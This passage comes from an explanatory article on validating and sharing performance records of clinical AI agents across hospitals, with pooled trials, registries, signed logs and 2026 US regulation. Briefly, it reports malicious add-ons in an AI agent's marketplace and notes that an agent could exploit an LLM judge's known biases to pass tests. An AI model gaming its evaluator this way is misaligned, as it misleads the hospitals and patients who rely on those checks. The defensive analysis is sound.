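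CHAI proposed a central network of private laboratories that would test algorithms for hospitals. The Biden administration favoured the idea, and the Trump administration opposes it. The worry is that a private coalition with many industry members could entrench the largest vendors and become an unofficial regulator. A public body would avoid some of these problems, but Palmieri and colleagues note that the FDA would need a much larger budget to cover all health AI.

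### The case for local checking

Bergman wants a powerful central body, even though the line "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer" sounds like an argument against one. Bergman was commenting on a White House order on voluntary federal review of the most capable models before release, and objected that such a review looks only at the model, when patients are harmed by a model connected to particular records, rules and staff.

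A central laboratory can find out that a new version has started to confuse two drugs, but not that Hospital B's laboratory tool returns an empty list when the system is down, that its pharmacists phone the psychiatric clinic before renewing lithium, or that its referrals go to an inbox nobody opens at weekends. The Epic sepsis tool did well on Epic's own data and much worse at some hospitals, and more testing at Epic would not have shown a particular hospital whether it was one of them.

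Central approval may also lead hospitals to check less. If a federal office certifies the refill agent, a busy medication safety committee will be tempted to rely on the certificate instead of doing its own checks. If the office then missed a fault, every hospital would have it at once and few would be looking for it.

However, hospitals that are required to check locally may still do it badly. They have had to review their clinicians for years, and many fill in the forms without learning much. If every 40-bed hospital had to run a full validation, many would probably produce similar boilerplate. Hospitals are more likely to check honestly if the checks are short and cover only what the hospital alone can see.

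### Relying on another hospital's assessment

In a middle option between these positions, one site agrees to adopt another's assessment and send back its own results. Medicare allows this for telemedicine clinicians. That rule covers only people, but hospitals could write a similar contract for an agent.

Suppose Hospital C has 50 refill requests a week and uses the same records system as Hospital B. Hospital B gives it the replay results, the list of faults it found and fixed, and the share of planted errors its pharmacists caught. It also promises to tell Hospital C within a day if it stops using the agent or receives a new version. Hospital C checks its own tools and refill rules, replays some of its own old requests, and runs a supervised trial. It then reports back every month. Its reports should give the number of requests and the number checked as well as the errors, which is more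 than the telemedicine rule requires.

Small hospitals can also pool their trials. Ten hospitals like Hospital C would together receive 500 requests a week and finish a 1,600-request trial in a little over three weeks. Each would review 160 requests, which takes one pharmacist about eight hours.

The pooled result is weak evidence about any one of the ten hospitals. If a badly connected tool caused a 2% rate of serious errors at one hospital, that hospital would have only a 4% chance of seeing none in its 160 requests, so it would probably notice. At a 1% rate, it would see none about one time in five. The hospitals should therefore look at both how many errors there are and where they occur. Three serious errors in 1,600 requests would pass Hospital B's test, but if all three occurred at one hospital, that hospital should stop the agent.

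Pooling helps even more after admission. If the serious error rate is 0.1%, a hospital that audits 200 approvals a month will see a serious error about once in five months. If an update raises the rate to 0.5%, the hospital will still see none in more than a third of months. Twenty hospitals that share their audits would see about four serious errors a month before the update and about 20 after it, so they would notice the increase within weeks.

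All this depends on Hospital B being a careful assessor. In 2026, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals that use AI responsibly. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* explains that the certification covers an organisation's governance, monitoring and training, and doesn't validate any AI product. Certification would therefore be some evidence that Hospital B keeps proper records, but not that the refill agent works. The share of planted errors its pharmacists caught would be better evidence that Hospital B assesses carefully. Hospital C should also ask who paid for the assessment, because a hospital that receives a discount from the vendor has a reason to be lenient.

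### What sites would have to share

| Information | Why the next site needs it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Version of the model and instructions, with dates | The errors may belong to a version no longer on sale | The vendor gives only a product name, or changes the model behind the same name |
| Configuration: tools, permissions, rules | It shows how much of the agent the next site must rebuild | The site sends the standard settings and omits its own changes |
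| Task counts, by type of request | They turn errors into rates and allow for a different mix of patients | Thousands of easy requests hide poor results on the hard ones |
| Errors, by severity, with the number of decisions reviewed | They are the record itself | A site that reviews little finds little |
| Withdrawals and pauses, with reasons | They reveal the sites where the agent failed | The site lets its contract lapse and reports nothing |

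Utah may soon require hospitals to write some of this down. On 24 November 2026, its AI office posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes, a hospital would have to record six things for each AI tool:

- which version it runs
- how much the tool does before a clinician decides
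- which patients it uses the tool on
- who may act on the output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it
- whom it tells when the tool fails
- who is legally responsible.

The state would enforce this through the hospital's licence. The six answers are the facts Hospital B had to get from Hospital A before it could interpret the 20 errors. But they don't include a task count or an error rate, so a hospital could answer all six questions perfectly and still have no track record to pass on.

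From 28 December 2026, however, a new federal rule will stop requiring certified health record systems to disclose how a predictive tool was built and how well it performs. Utah's draft would have hospitals obtain that information themselves before using a tool. A large health system can make disclosure a condition of buying the tool, but a vendor may refuse a rural hospital's request.

### Incident databases, identities and signed records

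Some ways of sharing results already exist. Manufacturers must tell the FDA when a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury, and anyone can search the reports. The reports don't include how often people used the device, so they have the same defect as federal crash data, which don't include mileage. They also omit any agent that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms from AI of all kinds, relies heavily on news coverage, which will rarely include errors like a wrongly renewed blood pressure tablet.

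The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance recommends confidential, de-identified reporting of AI safety events to independent organisations. Confidentiality should encourage hospitals to be frank, but the reports those organisations share are useful to Hospital B only if they still name the product and version. If a report identifies the product that approved a dangerous refill only as "a medication agent", Hospital B can't tell whether it is about to buy that agent.

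Identity schemes instead help a site know which agent it is dealing with. Agent2Agent, an open standard for communication between agents, uses "agent cards" that list an agent's skills and how to reach it. Agents rely on these unchecked descriptions when they delegate work. A card that lists "renews prescriptions" may be accurate when the agent is bought but wrong after the next update. Red Hat cites a 2026 audit of the add-on marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in which 12% of the add-ons were malicious.

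Testing agents against their cards helps, but a vendor can work around the tests. Red Hat's tool uses a language model to judge the replies, and the company acknowledges that the judge may share the agent's blind spots and that an agent could exploit the judge's known biases.

A more useful identity would be a code computed from the exact model version, instructions, tool descriptions and permissions, so that changing any of them changed the code. Hospital B could then confirm that Hospital A's 10,000 requests belonged to the same configuration it was being offered. But many vendors rent their model from another company, and neither the vendor nor the hospital can inspect it. ALEC's draft would make companies keep an unalterable copy of each version's logic for two years so that state auditors could replay a decision, but it exempts parts the company can't access, such as general-purpose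 language models. For an agent like the one in the refill example, the copy might leave out the language model, which makes most of the decisions.

Signing performance records would make later changes to the figures detectable. Hospital A's software would sign its error log with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that Hospital A issued the log and that nobody had altered it since. Companies already sign software updates this way, so the technology is ready. According to Palmieri and colleagues' summary, the Joint Commission and CHAI guidance recommends monitoring and reporting but does not include signed logs.

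A signature would stop a vendor from deleting three of the 20 errors before showing the log to Hospital B. It wouldn't help if Hospital A's pharmacists had approved the drafts without reading them, because signing the log doesn't make the reviews any more careful. The vendor could also show Hospital B the signed logs from its five best sites and withhold the log from the sixth.

### When sites stay silent

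Missing reports are a greater danger than false ones. Suppose ten hospitals each handle 1,000 refill requests. The agent makes two serious errors at each of eight hospitals and 20 at each of the other two. The true rate is 56 errors in 10,000, or 0.56%. If the two bad sites stop using the agent and report nothing, a shared registry will show 16 errors in 8,000, or 0.2%, and eight hospitals with identical results. This understates the average by almost two-thirds and hides the variation between sites, which was the main reason for wanting records from ten hospitals.

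The record of the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) suggests that hospitals will stay silent about agents they withdraw unless the reporting system is designed to prevent it. After 17 years, almost half of hospitals had never reported a clinician to the NPDB, although the law required them to report serious actions. A hospital that withdraws an agent has similar reasons for saying nothing. It may fear a dispute with the vendor, or questions about patients who have already been harmed.

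Liability makes the choice harder. Under Utah's draft, anyone able to configure or switch off a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output could be sued for malpractice, and Nonalgorithmic notes that this might include the hospital. A patient's lawyer could then use a log of known errors. But some evidence suggests that openness can also protect clinicians. In a Brown University study that Nonalgorithmic cites, 652 adults judged a case in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. When told that an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% sided with the patient, but only 48.8% did when also told that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A clinician can use that defence only if somebody has measured the false alarm rate.

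The design of a registry could remove some of the temptation to stay silent:

- **The vendor lists every site** that has ever used the agent, including those that left. Hospital B can then see which sites are missing and phone them.
- **Software sends the counts** each month, including months with no errors, so that a gap is visible and nobody has to decide to report.
- **Any pause counts**, however short. The NPDB's 30-day threshold gave hospitals a reason to choose 25-day suspensions.
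- **Contracts may not forbid** a hospital from discussing the agent's errors with other hospitals.

A vendor could still leave a site off the list. But hospitals could check it against the sites they know about, and a false list in a sales contract is more serious for the vendor than an omission from a brochure. Until such a registry exists, Hospital B can write these terms into its own contract and ask for the full list of past customers before it signs.

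### What is law in December 2026

Most of the ideas in this debate have no legal force. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the United States has no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI. State legislators introduced more than 280 bills on health AI in the first half of 2026, and 22 states had enacted 33 of them by the end of July. Brian Anderson, who runs CHAI, told hospitals to expect a patchwork of rules for the next year or two.

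| Measure | Status | Effect on a new site |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's agreements that relax rules for one AI product | Law | The state sets the conditions for each pilot |
| End of the federal disclosure rule for predictive tools | Final rule, from 28 December 2026 | Hospitals must ask vendors for the information |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Voluntary guidance | Recommends local validation |
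| Joint Commission AI certification | Voluntary | Assesses the hospital, not the agent |
| AMA framework | Professional guidance | Would authorise specific functions |
| Bressman's and Bergman's licences | Academic proposals | Central licence, with local checks |
| Clinical AI Services Act | Draft model bill | One state's full licence would normally bind the next |
| Utah's clinical AI draft | Proposed for 2027 | Hospitals would document every tool |
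| Healthy Technology Act of 2025 | Bill in Congress | AI could prescribe without human approval |

Following the guidance was not a condition of accreditation when Palmieri and colleagues wrote in December 2025, but they expect judges to consult it when deciding whether a hospital took reasonable care. This could leave a small hospital liable for skipping a validation it couldn't afford, although courts may allow for limited resources.

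The Clinical AI Services Act has made little progress. Earlier versions failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and ALEC did not include the act among the 74 model policies it approved at its annual meeting that summer. Supporters are likely to try again in the 2027 sessions. In Congress, a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own, which would give vendors a strong reason to move agents to new sites quickly.

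Utah's draft would have the most direct effect on a plan like Hospital B's. Under the draft, a clinician's review is meaningful only if it covers the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient. Checking a sample, checking afterwards, or giving a reviewer too many cases to judge properly doesn't count. The supervised trial would therefore qualify if the pharmacists had enough time and the legal authority to act as reviewers, but the next-day checks and random audits would not. An agent that acts without meaningful review could operate in Utah only under an agreement with the state. A Utah hospital could choose the patients, run the trial and stop the agent whenever it liked, but it would need that agreement before the agent sent its first unreviewed refill, even if the agent had an excellent local record.
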